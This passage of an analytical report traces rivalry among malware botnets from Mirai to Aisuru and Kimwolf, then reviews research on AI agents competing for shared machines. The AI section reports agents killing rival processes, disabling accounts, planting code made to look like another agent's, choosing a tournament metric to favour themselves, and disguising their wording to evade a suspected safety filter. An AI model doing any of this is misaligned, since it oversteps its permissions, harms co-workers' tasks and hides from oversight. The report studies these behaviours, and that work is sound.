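The locks don't explain this stability, because infections were short. Routers stayed infected for an average of 12 hours before restarting, though some infections lasted far longer, including one of 100 days on the host in the earlier examples. After a restart, the same strain usually came back. It took 1.5 hours on average, compared with 33 hours for all reinfections. Since most reinfections were by the same strain, those by a different one must have taken more than two and a half days on average.

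Griffioen attributes the difference to the operator's list of devices and their passwords. When Mirai finds a password that works, it sends it to the operator's server, so the operator can return to the device without searching or guessing. He suspects that some operators also watched for devices that had dropped out and reinfected them at once, but he could not confirm this from outside. Either way, the incumbent's advantage came from its operator's knowledge of the device, which remained after the malware was gone.

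Larger botnets also picked up freed devices faster, presumably because they had more devices searching. The correlation between size and time was −0.50, so size explains a quarter of the variation between strains (the square of the correlation), rather than the half that Griffioen writes it can explain.

### Good locks on small botnets

In the 2018 data, 8.9% of infected devices carried more than one strain at the same time, so the first arrival did not always lock out later ones. This happened because Mirai's original code searched for devices through two entry points but closed only one of them, and most of its descendants kept this flaw. MIORI shared 5,680 of its devices with other strains, and JOSHO shared 3,726.

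The researchers found no rivals running alongside two other strains, MASUTA and SORA, whose developers appear to have corrected the mistake. Keeping rivals out did not make either strain one of the largest. Over the six weeks, MASUTA held 5,338 devices and SORA 4,631, each less than 3% of the total. MIORI was about fourteen times as large as MASUTA, even though it was much worse at keeping rivals out.

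Having a new way to break into devices mattered more. After MASUTA's author added a single password, the default for an old video recorder, the botnet took over 2,645 devices in Vietnam in one day, growing from 810 devices to 3,455. Another strain, AKUMA, used 17 password combinations that no other strain did, and its devices were heavily concentrated in Japan.

Strains also suited some networks better than others. In one network, MIORI's infections lasted 106 minutes on average and MASUTA's 32, while infections by a strain called Hajime lasted nine times the network's average. The devices didn't all restart together, which rules out a power cut or a coordinated cleanup. Griffioen concludes that malware often crashes the device it is on, which means a strain can lose devices that no rival has attacked.

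Within a single network, arriving early seems to have helped. Griffioen reports that once a strain was established in a network, it tended to keep the majority share there. The reported data don't separate the effect of arriving early from that of having the right passwords, since a strain with a good password list for a network would both get in first and keep winning. This is still the result in the study that most favours the conjecture, though it applies only to parts of the internet.

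### What keeps an incumbent in place

Griffioen and Doerr were most surprised to find that these botnets can't sustain themselves and would die out without their operators' repeated efforts to spread them. On an average day, 27,182 devices became infected and 26,757 became clean. The researchers put the reproduction number at 1.0033, which means new infections barely replaced the ones lost.

The figure of 1.0033 doesn't show by itself that the botnets needed help. The reproduction number in the earlier models describes an infected host surrounded by free ones. Griffioen and Doerr measured a population whose size had already settled, and in any such population each infection causes about one new infection, however fast it could spread among free hosts.

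Other observations support the claim better. Strains sometimes gained many devices in a sudden burst, whereas random searching by thousands of devices should produce a steady flow. Every strain tended to shrink during the study. In almost all of them, infected devices found new victims but left the operator's server to install the malware.

An incumbent of this kind keeps its lead only while its operator keeps reinfecting devices, and that matters much more than when it arrived. The operator's server holds both the list of working passwords and the program that installs the malware. Most of the devices restart within days, so if the operator loses the server or gives up, a rival can take them.

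Malware that did all of this itself would not depend on its operator in the same way. Hajime was already close to that in 2018, because its infected devices installed the malware on new ones without a central server.

### Hajime and Mozi, 2022–2023

Hajime's later history suggests that botnets can last without an operator's attention. Its developers had not updated it since 2018, and the operators of Mozi, a similar botnet, were arrested in June 2021. When *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* tracked both from July 2022 to February 2023, Hajime still had about 14,300 devices on an average day and Mozi about 17,100. Hajime was shrinking by only 11.5 devices a day and Mozi by 1.3. In both botnets, infected devices passed instructions to each other, so there was no command server that could be shut down.

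Neither botnet was winning. The 611 possible takeovers mentioned earlier came from 3.8% of the 16,221 internet addresses where both botnets had appeared within a day of each other. When an address switched from one botnet to the other and back, the researchers assumed that two devices were sharing it. They counted a possible takeover only if one botnet replaced the other within six hours and the two never overlapped.

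The number may be so low because both botnets close entry points after infecting a device, so each kept the other out. Or perhaps few devices were vulnerable to both in the first place.

Lockout alone doesn't easily explain why only two or three devices a day changed hands, because devices restarted often. The median infection lasted 5.6 hours for Hajime and 7.3 hours for Mozi, and each day the researchers recorded about 22,000 identities that were new to either botnet, many of them the same devices after a restart. Hajime can't survive a restart, so each restart gave Mozi a chance to infect the device first. If the two botnets had been targeting the same devices, far more should have changed hands.

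Direct evidence also supports the explanation that the two botnets infected different devices. Hajime had 10 ways into devices and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four. Of the 11,444 Hajime-infected devices that the researchers could look up in a public catalogue, 4,631 came from a router maker whose devices Hajime could exploit by a method Mozi lacked. Four countries had 93% of Mozi's infections, while Hajime's were spread widely.

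Mozi probably still locked Hajime out of some devices. It copies itself to a location from which it restarts when the device reboots, so Hajime has little or no chance to get in. The takeover count is also weakened by its assumption that the two botnets never run on the same device at once. Griffioen and Doerr's data showed that such locks can fail, so a few of the cases the researchers classed as shared addresses may have been shared devices. But the count would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the two botnets to have been in serious contest.

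The researchers speculate that operators choose unusual entry methods to avoid competition. This would let them deal with rivals without fighting, but only as long as each botnet keeps to its own methods, which adaptive malware need not do.

### Aisuru and the end of Rapper Bot, 2025

Aisuru appeared in the second half of 2024, eight years after Mirai, and its developers built it on Mirai's published code. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that by October 2025 it had outcompeted virtually every other botnet of Internet of Things devices and controlled an estimated 300,000 of them. This is the strongest recorded case of dominance, but it rests on the judgement of a journalist and the experts he spoke to, not on a measurement of Aisuru's share of infected devices.

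Aisuru arrived late and grew only partly by taking rivals' devices. The Chinese security company XLab reported that the group behind Aisuru had allegedly broken into a router maker's update server in April 2025 and used it to spread the malware. The group also had a member whose job was to find new vulnerabilities.

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running Rapper Bot, which had competed directly with Aisuru for devices, and the authorities seized its control servers. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets then divided up Rapper Bot's devices. He said restarting and cleaning the devices made little difference because something else would generally infect them again within minutes.

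Figures from Lumen, a network company that could see traffic to Aisuru's servers, fit this account. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that just after Rapper Bot fell, the daily number of devices contacting those servers rose from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 within days. The figures don't show how many of the added devices had belonged to Rapper Bot.

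Aisuru did not have to evict its rival, because the authorities had already cut the devices off from their operator. Aisuru was searching on a large scale when the devices became available. It benefited from the removal of a competitor without contributing to it, like the free rider in the earlier example.

### Kimwolf overtakes Aisuru

Kimwolf, the botnet that overtook Aisuru, was run by the same people. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes the two as separate codebases and says their operators moved from routers and cameras to Android television boxes around August 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) dates Kimwolf's launch to October, saying the operators used Aisuru to seed the new botnet.

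Kimwolf could reach devices inside home networks, which routers normally shield. This gave it a large supply of devices that earlier botnets mostly couldn't reach. Lumen counted about 800,000 infected devices by mid-October 2025, and by January 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported more than two million.

Kimwolf's advantage lasted only a few months. On 2 January 2026, the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf relied on. This slowed its spread somewhat, but several other botnets then copied the method and began competing for the same devices. JackSkid was one of the botnets that searched internal networks for devices in the same way.

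Meanwhile, Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 of the group's command servers in four months. Each time, the operators had new ones working within hours. Like the Mirai operators of 2018, they kept their position by constantly repairing their botnet.

### The March 2026 takedown and what followed

On 19 March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany carried out a takedown of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, to cut them off from their operators. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska said in *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* that police in Canada and Germany had acted against the operators at the same time. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

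According to court documents reported in Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026), Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. Kimwolf issued about an eighth as many commands as Aisuru but had several times as many devices as the 300,000 estimated for Aisuru, so ranking the botnets by attack commands does not show which controlled the most devices.

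A successor may have been active almost immediately. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes Nokia Deepfield's research on a new Mirai variant that was infecting exposed devices and removing rival malware at nearly the same time as the takedown. This is the only evidence here that botnets competing to succeed Aisuru evicted one another, and it is second-hand. The reports on Rapper Bot and on Kimwolf's imitators describe competition for the same devices but don't show that one program deleted another. Mirai's code from 2016 is still better evidence of eviction.

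Later news is mostly about attacks, and reports differ on whether action against botnets has helped. In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported that the takedown of Aisuru and Kimwolf had not improved the situation in Russia, relying on StormWall, a company that sells DDoS protection. In September, Woollacott's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026) reported that police action had some effect on the number of attacks, but that "super-botnets" and hijacked cloud servers had made them more intense.

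By October at least one large company, Cloudflare, was reporting a rise in DDoS attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). Each protection company sees mainly attacks on its own customers, which could partly explain why their counts disagree.

New botnets have continued to appear. Nozomi Networks' *Kairos Hold'em* describes Kairos, a previously undocumented flooding botnet, and on 26 November CNews' *Эксперты StormWall обнаружили в России первые DDoS-атаки с участием ботнета Kairos* (2026) reported its first attacks in Russia. Attack counts and the discovery of a new botnet cannot establish whether anyone has taken over Aisuru's position. That would require counting infected devices by operator, as Griffioen and Doerr did in 2018.

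### The record against the conjecture

The conjecture predicts that the first capable system to arrive will end up in control and stay there. These are the clearest leaders in the ten-year record:

| Leader | Position at its height | Length of lead | Was it first? | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mirai, 2016 | Largest of 33 groups by lookups at one provider | Weeks | Ahead of its copies, but not of older botnets | Newer groups, soon after its code became public |
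| MIORI, 2018 | On 37% of infected devices over six weeks | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Aisuru, 2025 | Ahead of nearly all rivals, about 300,000 devices | Months | No | Its operators' own Kimwolf |
| Kimwolf, 2025–2026 | More than two million devices | About five months | Apparently first to spread by its route | Disclosure and imitators slowed it, then the takedown |

No leading botnet is known to have held its position for a year, and none was the first on devices of this kind. The original Mirai is the clearest test, because its rivals began as copies of it and it had a two-month start on them, yet it lost the lead within weeks. The record does not support the idea that an early start alone leads to lasting control of a whole population of devices.

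There is some evidence that arriving early brings advantages tied to a particular route or set of devices. MASUTA made large gains by being first to use one password, and Kimwolf by being first to use its way into home networks. Those gains were safest while nobody else had the route. The operator's knowledge of individual devices also helped a strain recover them after a restart. However, these advantages don't stop a newcomer that has a different route.

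Families of code have stayed dominant much longer than any operator has. Mirai's descendants made up 87% of the addresses in the 2018 study, and Aisuru was still using Mirai's code in 2025. The code's survival doesn't amount to one lasting winner, because copying it created rival operators who fought over devices and flooded each other's servers.

The number of operators is uncertain, so control could have been more or less concentrated than the malware names suggest. Anyone could call their malware MIRAI, and in 2018 about 7% of the devices using that name ran a version whose lists of addresses to avoid had been altered. Conversely, two strains with different names, XWIFZ and AKUMA, shared many of the servers that installed them, so one group may have run both.

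Botnet sizes are also estimates, and they can vary greatly with the counting method. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai's searches from 55.4 million internet addresses over seven months, although no more than about 600,000 devices were infected at once, because providers keep giving devices new addresses. Published estimates for Aisuru and Kimwolf together range from one million to four million devices. A 20% or 30% difference in size between two botnets may mean nothing unless the same researchers counted both in the same way.

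These leaders also dominated only among routers, cameras and television boxes, which are a small selection of the hosts that malware can use. A botnet can hold most of the vulnerable cameras without affecting who controls office computers or rented servers. Even among home devices, Hajime and Mozi coexisted with almost no contact. None of the studies measured a contest for data-centre graphics processors.

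Finally, telescopes and decoys detect only programs that search for new victims, and protection companies notice only botnets that flood their customers. An incumbent that took over a set of devices, locked them and stopped spreading could go uncounted for years. The record therefore shows that no aggressive flooding botnet has kept a lasting lead, but it is weaker evidence about malware whose operator wants it to go unnoticed.

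## What do AI agents do when others work against them on the same machine?

An AI agent that loses a device can work out why and change its plan, whereas the botnets in the ten-year record ran fixed code and could do neither. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary coding assistants that is the closest anyone has come to watching AI agents fight over a machine. Nobody told the agents to attack anything, but they could not all carry out their instructions.

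### Three agents, one program, three languages

Anthropic's researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth virtual machine held an application's server code, written in Python. The researchers assigned each agent to convert this code to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) and let the agents work for four hours without telling them about each other.

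Each model was tested in 120 of these episodes. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, the later Opus 4.8, and the more powerful Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

The task left almost no room for sharing, because if the back end ends up in Rust, the agents told to use Go and TypeScript have both failed. In terms of the earlier payoff model, an agent that tolerates a successful rival keeps none of the value. The set-up is therefore closer to two malware systems that each need a whole graphics card than to two that spy on the same laptop.

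### From suspicion to exclusion

Every model quickly made the mistake of assuming that the others were obstructing it on purpose. This is understandable, because an agent that puts its own version into service and later finds a different one running has evidence of interference, and its instructions include no innocent explanation. If it then protects its version by shutting down whatever replaces it, the other two agents also see evidence of interference, which is now deliberate.

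The agents used more aggressive methods as the episodes went on. They wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rivals' programs and stopped them, and they disabled one another's accounts on the shared machine. Some planted harmful code that appeared to come from another agent. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's guard program would leave it alone.

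Anthropic calls some of this code self-replicating malware but reports no spread beyond the experiment's own machines, so the code was not a worm that moved through a network searching for new hosts. The agents did come up with eviction and lockout, the two main methods in the history of botnet rivalry, within hours and without a list of rivals to work from. Such lists have long been weak against programs that change their names, and one Opus 4.8 agent, expecting its rivals to search for its script by name, chose a name meant to avoid detection.

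An operator can write eviction into malware, and selection can spread it, but a goal might also be enough by itself to make an agent evict its rivals. These agents had only a conversion to finish, and they attacked their rivals as a step towards finishing it. This is direct evidence that a goal can be enough, even in models whose developer had trained them to avoid harmful behaviour.

### How the fights ended

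The researchers sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights or locking their accounts. It ended by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue. It ended in a truce if every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The fourth group was episodes that never settled.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120.

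That figure is too high to be luck, but it comes from 120 repetitions of one scenario. A different task or a fourth agent could change the result. The four groups also classify fights by how they ended, not by who held the machine afterwards. Passivity leaves one agent in control, just as force does. A truce can too, if the other two agents agree to withdraw, so a high rate of truces is compatible with a single winner.

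In many of the successful episodes, the agents left each other notes in the project's files or in the comments that accompany each change to the code. They apologised, removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Netsky's and Bagle's creators also left each other messages in code, but those messages were insults.

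### Locking out first, negotiating afterwards

Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the fight by force, then reversed what it had done, and all three agents agreed to a truce.

A Mythos Preview agent's reasoning shows how an agent could arrive at the first step. The agent noted that it could remove the others' administrator rights and that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it weighed that harm against an endless cycle of replacements that would leave the application unusable. An incumbent in the payoff model makes the same comparison.

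Locking the others out protects an agent while it negotiates. Fearon's two gunslingers can't make peace because each may be shot while talking. An agent that has locked out the other two can offer terms, even generous ones, without that risk. The value of moving first was therefore partly defensive. Anthropic does not report how often the agent that locked the others out kept its own version in the end, so it is unknown whether moving first also brought better terms.

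Moving first isn't the same as arriving first, however. All three agents began together, so the experiment had no incumbent. A simple calculation shows when an earlier arrival would help. Suppose two agents can each lock the other out permanently, and whoever does so first wins. The incumbent takes m minutes on average to do it and the newcomer takes n, each counted from its own arrival and with the same chance in every minute. If the incumbent has a lead of t minutes, its chance of winning is:

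1 − e^(−t/m) × m/(m + n)

The table uses illustrative times, with m = 30.

| Incumbent's lead | Newcomer equally fast (n = 30) | Newcomer twice as fast (n = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 64% | 52% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 91% |

Under the formula, an incumbent with a long lead is almost certain to win, even against a faster newcomer. But the formula assumes that the incumbent starts closing the machine to others as soon as it arrives, before any rival exists, as Adylkuzz did in 2017. Anthropic's agents started excluding others after they noticed interference. An incumbent that waits like this gains nothing from its lead, because it starts acting only when the newcomer appears, so the first row of the table applies. It could do even worse, because the newcomer may notice the incumbent first.

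Speed then matters more than which system arrived first. Anthropic observes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly. This would favour the system with the newer model, which will often be the later one to arrive.

The lock in the experiment was also milder than most evictions. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, so an agent that lost access to the fourth machine kept running and could still object, and the winner could restore its access in moments. When a malware system deletes a rival from a host, no copy remains there to negotiate with, although others may survive elsewhere.

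### A contest to settle ownership

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a tournament. Each would produce its version of the application, and they would measure performance and keep the best one. In the episode Anthropic describes in most detail, the Rust version won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

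The Rust agent had expected to win. In its reasoning, it described a measurable contest as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It also reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Proposing the rules was therefore a subtler way of moving first than locking an account.

Tournaments of this kind address one of Fearon's two explanations for war, that rivals who are unsure of each other's strength may fight to find out. A trial that both accept can show who is stronger with less damage. Tournaments don't address the other explanation, that nobody can enforce a promise. The losers could have gone back to fighting, and Anthropic mentions nothing outside the agents' own agreement that held them to the result. They kept their word anyway, which is hard to explain by self-interest as their instructions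 defined it.

A speed test is also weak evidence of which agent would win a fight. It worked because all three agents accepted that the better application should survive. Two malware systems would need a similar standard, and it isn't obvious what that would be, since neither operator cares which program makes better use of a stolen processor if the other operator gets the income.

### What a truce seems to require

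Anthropic suspects that two things make a truce possible. The first is consistently considering what the other agents are thinking and predicting how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals, and Anthropic attributes their escalation to this. The second is judging when to stop. An agent that can work unsupervised for hours needs to recognise when a situation is ambiguous enough to hand back to a human.

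The researchers suspect this, but their experiment can't separate the two, because Mythos 5 differs from Opus 4.6 in far more than its grasp of other agents' goals. A LessWrong post that shares the report's title, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the possibility that Anthropic deliberately trained the model to cooperate. Its author could not tell whether that had happened or the cooperation had emerged by itself.

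If truces come from general intelligence, malware built on stronger models should become better at making them. If they come from a particular company's training, an operator could pick a model without that training or remove its effects from an open-weight model. The pattern of lockout followed by truce fits the second explanation slightly better, because it suggests that greater skill made force easier and that something else made the agents undo the lockouts. Anthropic similarly treats the disposition to cooperate as separate from other abilities.

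### When only the resources conflict

Mythos 5 agents had already fought over a machine without being given conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model in June, describes an episode that the company found while monitoring its own use of the model. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems, and a fault in the software that launched them sometimes put more than one in the same working folder. Those agents shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service.

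Many of the agents killed the others and tried to avoid being killed. They disguised their programs, launched decoys and wrote scripts that removed duplicates in the background. Some wrongly concluded that an automated safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down over certain words, so they began to write in a disguised vocabulary.

This is a closer parallel to rival malware than the August experiment in one respect. The agents' goals were compatible, since one agent's solution did no harm to another's, but they fought because they shared a workspace and a limited service, which is the third link of the conjecture. This case also limits what can be concluded from the 98%, because the same model that almost always made peace in one setting fought in another, and the system card mentions no truce. An agent that blames a filter for its losses has no reason to look for a rival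 it could talk to.

Anthropic found only one such incident and classes the behaviour as very rare, rarer than the violations it saw in less than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. But agents rarely share a workspace by accident, so the rate among all outputs is a poor measure of how often they fight when it happens.

Agents that share a system can get in each other's way even if none of them attacks. In another of the August experiments, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Malware systems competing for a host's connection could make it unusable for each other in the same way, even if neither recognised the other as an enemy.

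### How far the comparison with malware holds

The agents in the August experiment mistook their conflicting instructions for hostility, and correcting that mistake allowed them to stop. Two malware systems on one host might be right to see each other as hostile, because each serves an operator who would prefer the other gone. Learning more about the rival could therefore confirm the suspicion instead of removing it.

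Programs with conflicting interests can still have a reason to limit their fighting. Two cryptocurrency miners on the same machine, for example, compete only for its processor. If they could predict that fighting would make the machine's owner step in and lose them both their access, they would have a reason to stop even without goodwill. Anthropic's agents never had to rely on such a reason, so their truces are poor evidence about whether it would be enough.

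Because the three agents had legitimate tasks, they could ask a human to sort out their contradictory instructions. An agent that does this has done its job reasonably well, and the humans behind all three would want to know about the conflict. Malware can't appeal to the host's owner. It could contact its own operator if it has a channel, but that operator is a party to the dispute. Malware released to run without an operator has no human to ask.

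The agents' permissions were more realistic because each of the three had enough control over the shared machine to shut out the others, as malware systems with administrator rights can.

The three agents probably found it easier to agree because they were copies of the same model. They had the same training and would tend to find the same arguments persuasive, and in Anthropic's other tests copies often made identical choices. The way the model makes decisions may also have helped. The system card reports that Mythos 5 departs more often than earlier models from causal decision theory in problems where another party has predicted its decision. Under that theory, an agent weighs only what its choice causes and ignores what the choice reveals about how similar agents will choose. An agent that considers this evidence has a reason to spare its copies, because its own restraint suggests that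 they will hold back too. Anthropic does not draw this connection, and the reasoning would be weaker between rivals built on different models.

A truce also depends on whom an agent believes. Anthropic's agents were broadly truthful when they explained their instructions to one another, but a malware system could propose a truce merely to gain time. In a separate test, Anthropic's researchers asked a model to make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using four sources of information, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. The researchers did not warn the model that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. At higher rates of false reports, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, whereas the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The weaker models, which are closer in size to what malware could run on a captured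 machine, would presumably be easier to deceive with a false offer.

The experiment was in some ways harsher than a typical meeting of two malware systems. The back end could end up in only one language, whereas many hosts can run two intruders with little harm to either. The agents also could not move to another machine. Malware that meets a strong rival can often look for an unoccupied host instead, and by the numbers used earlier it would usually gain more by doing so. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents must contest one machine, but not how often they would choose to.

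### Programs bred to fight for one memory

An AI can also write the competing programs before the contest begins. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, usually 8,000 cells arranged in a circle. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Instructions and data occupy the same cells, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code and make it crash. The last warrior running wins. Warriors are written in a language that works only inside the simulator, so they can't affect a real device.

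The researchers, from MIT and the company Sakana AI, started with one warrior and had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, write and repeatedly modify challengers to it. The best challenger became the second warrior. In the next round, the model had to produce a warrior that did well against both, and each later round added the latest winner to the opposition without changing the older warriors. Within a round, the search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, not just the best overall, because an unpromising type sometimes led to a strong one. Results got worse when the researchers removed this feature.

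A warrior's score rewards both survival and killing. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over the length of the battle, and at every step the survivors split that step's points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 0.5 points for the first half and 1 point for the second, for a total of 1.5, and the loser gets 0.5.

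Training against one opponent produced specialists. The researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by humans. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one of the evolved warriors could beat or tie them, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The search still helped a great deal, since a warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7%.

Over several rounds, facing a changing set of rivals made the programs better against opponents they had not met. In 96 runs with different starting warriors, Kumar and colleagues tested each round's winner against 317 human-written warriors that it had not trained against. The average share that the winners beat or tied rose over the rounds. One of the strongest warriors beat 80% of its human-written opponents and tied with another 4%.

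Newer warriors were not always stronger against every opponent. In some groups of three, the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. These cycles were common when each new warrior trained only against the one before it, but fell by 77% when it trained against up to ten predecessors. A malware author who tests a new version against only the current leader might likewise produce one that an older rival can beat.

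Across the independent runs, the warriors' results against the human opponents also grew more similar from round to round, while their code stayed as varied as before. If malware followed the same pattern, systems by different authors would come to act alike while sharing little code. A system that checked for rivals against a list of known programs would then miss most of them, and recognising them by behaviour would work better. But the trend was weak. It appeared only in the average of many runs, and the curve that the researchers fitted implies that full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

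The best warriors tended to run many parallel processes while touching little of the memory. An opponent has to stop every process to win, much as anyone cleaning the Toronto network had to find every copy of the worm.

Core War has no incumbent, which is an important gap for the conjecture. Every warrior enters memory at a random position before the battle starts. Order matters only between rounds, where it favours the latecomer because each new warrior trains against predecessors that can no longer change. A newcomer's author has the same advantage over malware already in circulation. An incumbent that could keep learning would be in a different position. Kumar and colleagues suggest future work in which many agents adapt at the same time.

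The warriors also can't think once the battle has begun. They can't notice that a fight is harming both sides or propose a truce. Under the scoring rules, a warrior that spares its opponent also gives up half of the remaining points.

### Agents that attack, defend or join forces

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put autonomous agents under explicit orders to fight, with each side attacking the other's systems while defending its own. The contests were meant to test whether AI is better at attacking or at defending, and defenders had to keep their services available. That requirement makes the contests more like the problem facing malware that already occupies a machine. A program can easily close every route into a host if it doesn't need to keep the host working, but malware that is to keep using the machine unnoticed has to leave the owner's software working, which Adylkuzz failed to do.

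Attackers may also improve faster than defenders, because their success is easier to check. A developer can hide a file and see whether the agent retrieves it. It takes more judgement to decide whether a defender found the right intruder and removed it without harming anything else. Evicting a rival requires the same kind of judgement, so an incumbent's skill at telling a rival from a backup program could lag behind a newcomer's skill at breaking in.

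Agents may also act together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a swarm of OpenAI agents involved in an incident at Hugging Face, the library of AI models, as evidence that a goal can be dangerous even if agents pursue it only in some contexts. It gives the example of strong reward-seeking, the pursuit of a high score on the task at hand.

Whether agents fight or cooperate probably depends on how much one agent's success harms the others. If one agent can score high without lowering another's score, both can gain by sharing what they learn. Anthropic's agents had no such opportunity because the back end could end up in only one language. Stolen passwords are more like the first case and a full graphics card is more like the second, so the same malware might share passwords but fight over the card.

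The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that tests of one agent can't show how a larger group would develop, and that the safety documents companies publish with new models contain hardly any tests of several agents together. Even Anthropic's August experiment used only three agents, all of the same model, competing for one machine.

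## Could rival systems share devices or strike a deal?

Instead of one evicting the other, two malware systems can fail to notice each other, tolerate each other, keep to different devices, rent access or merge. Human operators have done all of these, and some of their arrangements lasted for years.

### Coexistence without a deal

Trend Micro found that nearly half the targets of one China-aligned spying group were also targets of a second, according to VPNCentral's *China-aligned attackers use ShadowPad and proxy tools in Asia espionage campaign*. The groups used some of the same tools, but the evidence suggested that they had exploited the same weaknesses independently. Two groups that break into the same organisation may still be on different machines, and neither necessarily knows about the other.

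Tolerance requires the incumbent to know about the newcomer and do nothing, as the quiet spy in the payoff model should. Systems can also stay apart because they infect devices by different routes, as Hajime and Mozi mostly did, or because their operators want different victims. Neither tolerance nor separation requires communication or trust, so both are possible even for malware with no operator.

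### Paying for a place on a host

In a pay-per-install market, a client pays a service to install a program on devices that the service or its suppliers have infected. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services by imitating the software that fetches clients' programs. In six months they collected more than a million downloads, containing 9,153 distinct programs. The operators of 12 of the 20 most common malware families at the time were buying installations this way.

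A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain but $7 or $8 in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia. Clients chose regions to suit their business. Fake antivirus software has to reach people who can read its warnings and pay. A spam program needs little more than an internet address, so the operators of Rustock, a large spam botnet, bought installations everywhere.

The services routinely put several clients' programs on the same device, and Caballero and colleagues saw no attempt to reserve a device for one client. A service could hardly promise exclusive use, because it couldn't tell what else was already running on the device, and the client couldn't check. When the researchers let one service's installer run freely, it led to at least ten other programs being installed within ten minutes, including password stealers, spam programs and a competing service's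 installer.

Suppliers in this market earn more by admitting more tenants, but each addition makes the owner more likely to notice and clean the device, which hurts every tenant already there. Suppose, for illustration, that an incumbent earns 1 a day from a device and has a 1% daily chance of losing it. Each tenant pays 12 in advance, takes 2% of the incumbent's original income and raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points. The first tenant costs the incumbent about 11, the second 9 and the third 8, so each is more profitable to admit than the one before. But once the third arrives, the first tenant's expected stay has dropped from 91 days to 77. If the incumbent took a share of its tenants' income instead of a fixed fee, it would have a reason to stop admitting more.

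### Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk

The best-known criminal partnership was between Emotet and TrickBot. Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing from bank accounts. By 2017 its operators had removed the banking component and were using Emotet to install other groups' malware, according to *The malware-as-a-service Emotet* (2021), a report by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency response team. Their customers included the operators of TrickBot, which was also banking malware. Without its banking component, Emotet no longer competed with TrickBot for the same accounts.

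TrickBot in turn brought in the ransomware Ryuk. The programs used a host one after another, so Ryuk made it useless to the others only after they had used it. CERT-FR's *Le rançongiciel Ryuk* (2020) notes that TrickBot had infected some victims as early as June 2018, before Ryuk struck them.

CERT-FR cites an estimate that Emotet's service cost about $2,000, and Symantec's suggestion that its operators may also have taken a share of customers' profits. TrickBot's code included a label identifying the campaign, and in 2020 one family of labels appeared only on copies that Emotet had delivered. Labels like these would let partners count the copies each supplier had delivered.

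In January 2021 police in several countries took control of Emotet's servers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) called Emotet a "primary door opener" for other criminals and named TrickBot and Ryuk among those that had benefited. Security Affairs reported that the ransomware gang Conti persuaded Emotet's former operator to rebuild it because no other supplier had managed to replace it. A miner's operator would have no such reason to revive a rival miner.

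The trade in access has continued since Emotet's peak. In June 2026 police acted against Amadey, which can also put other malware on a device, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues*.

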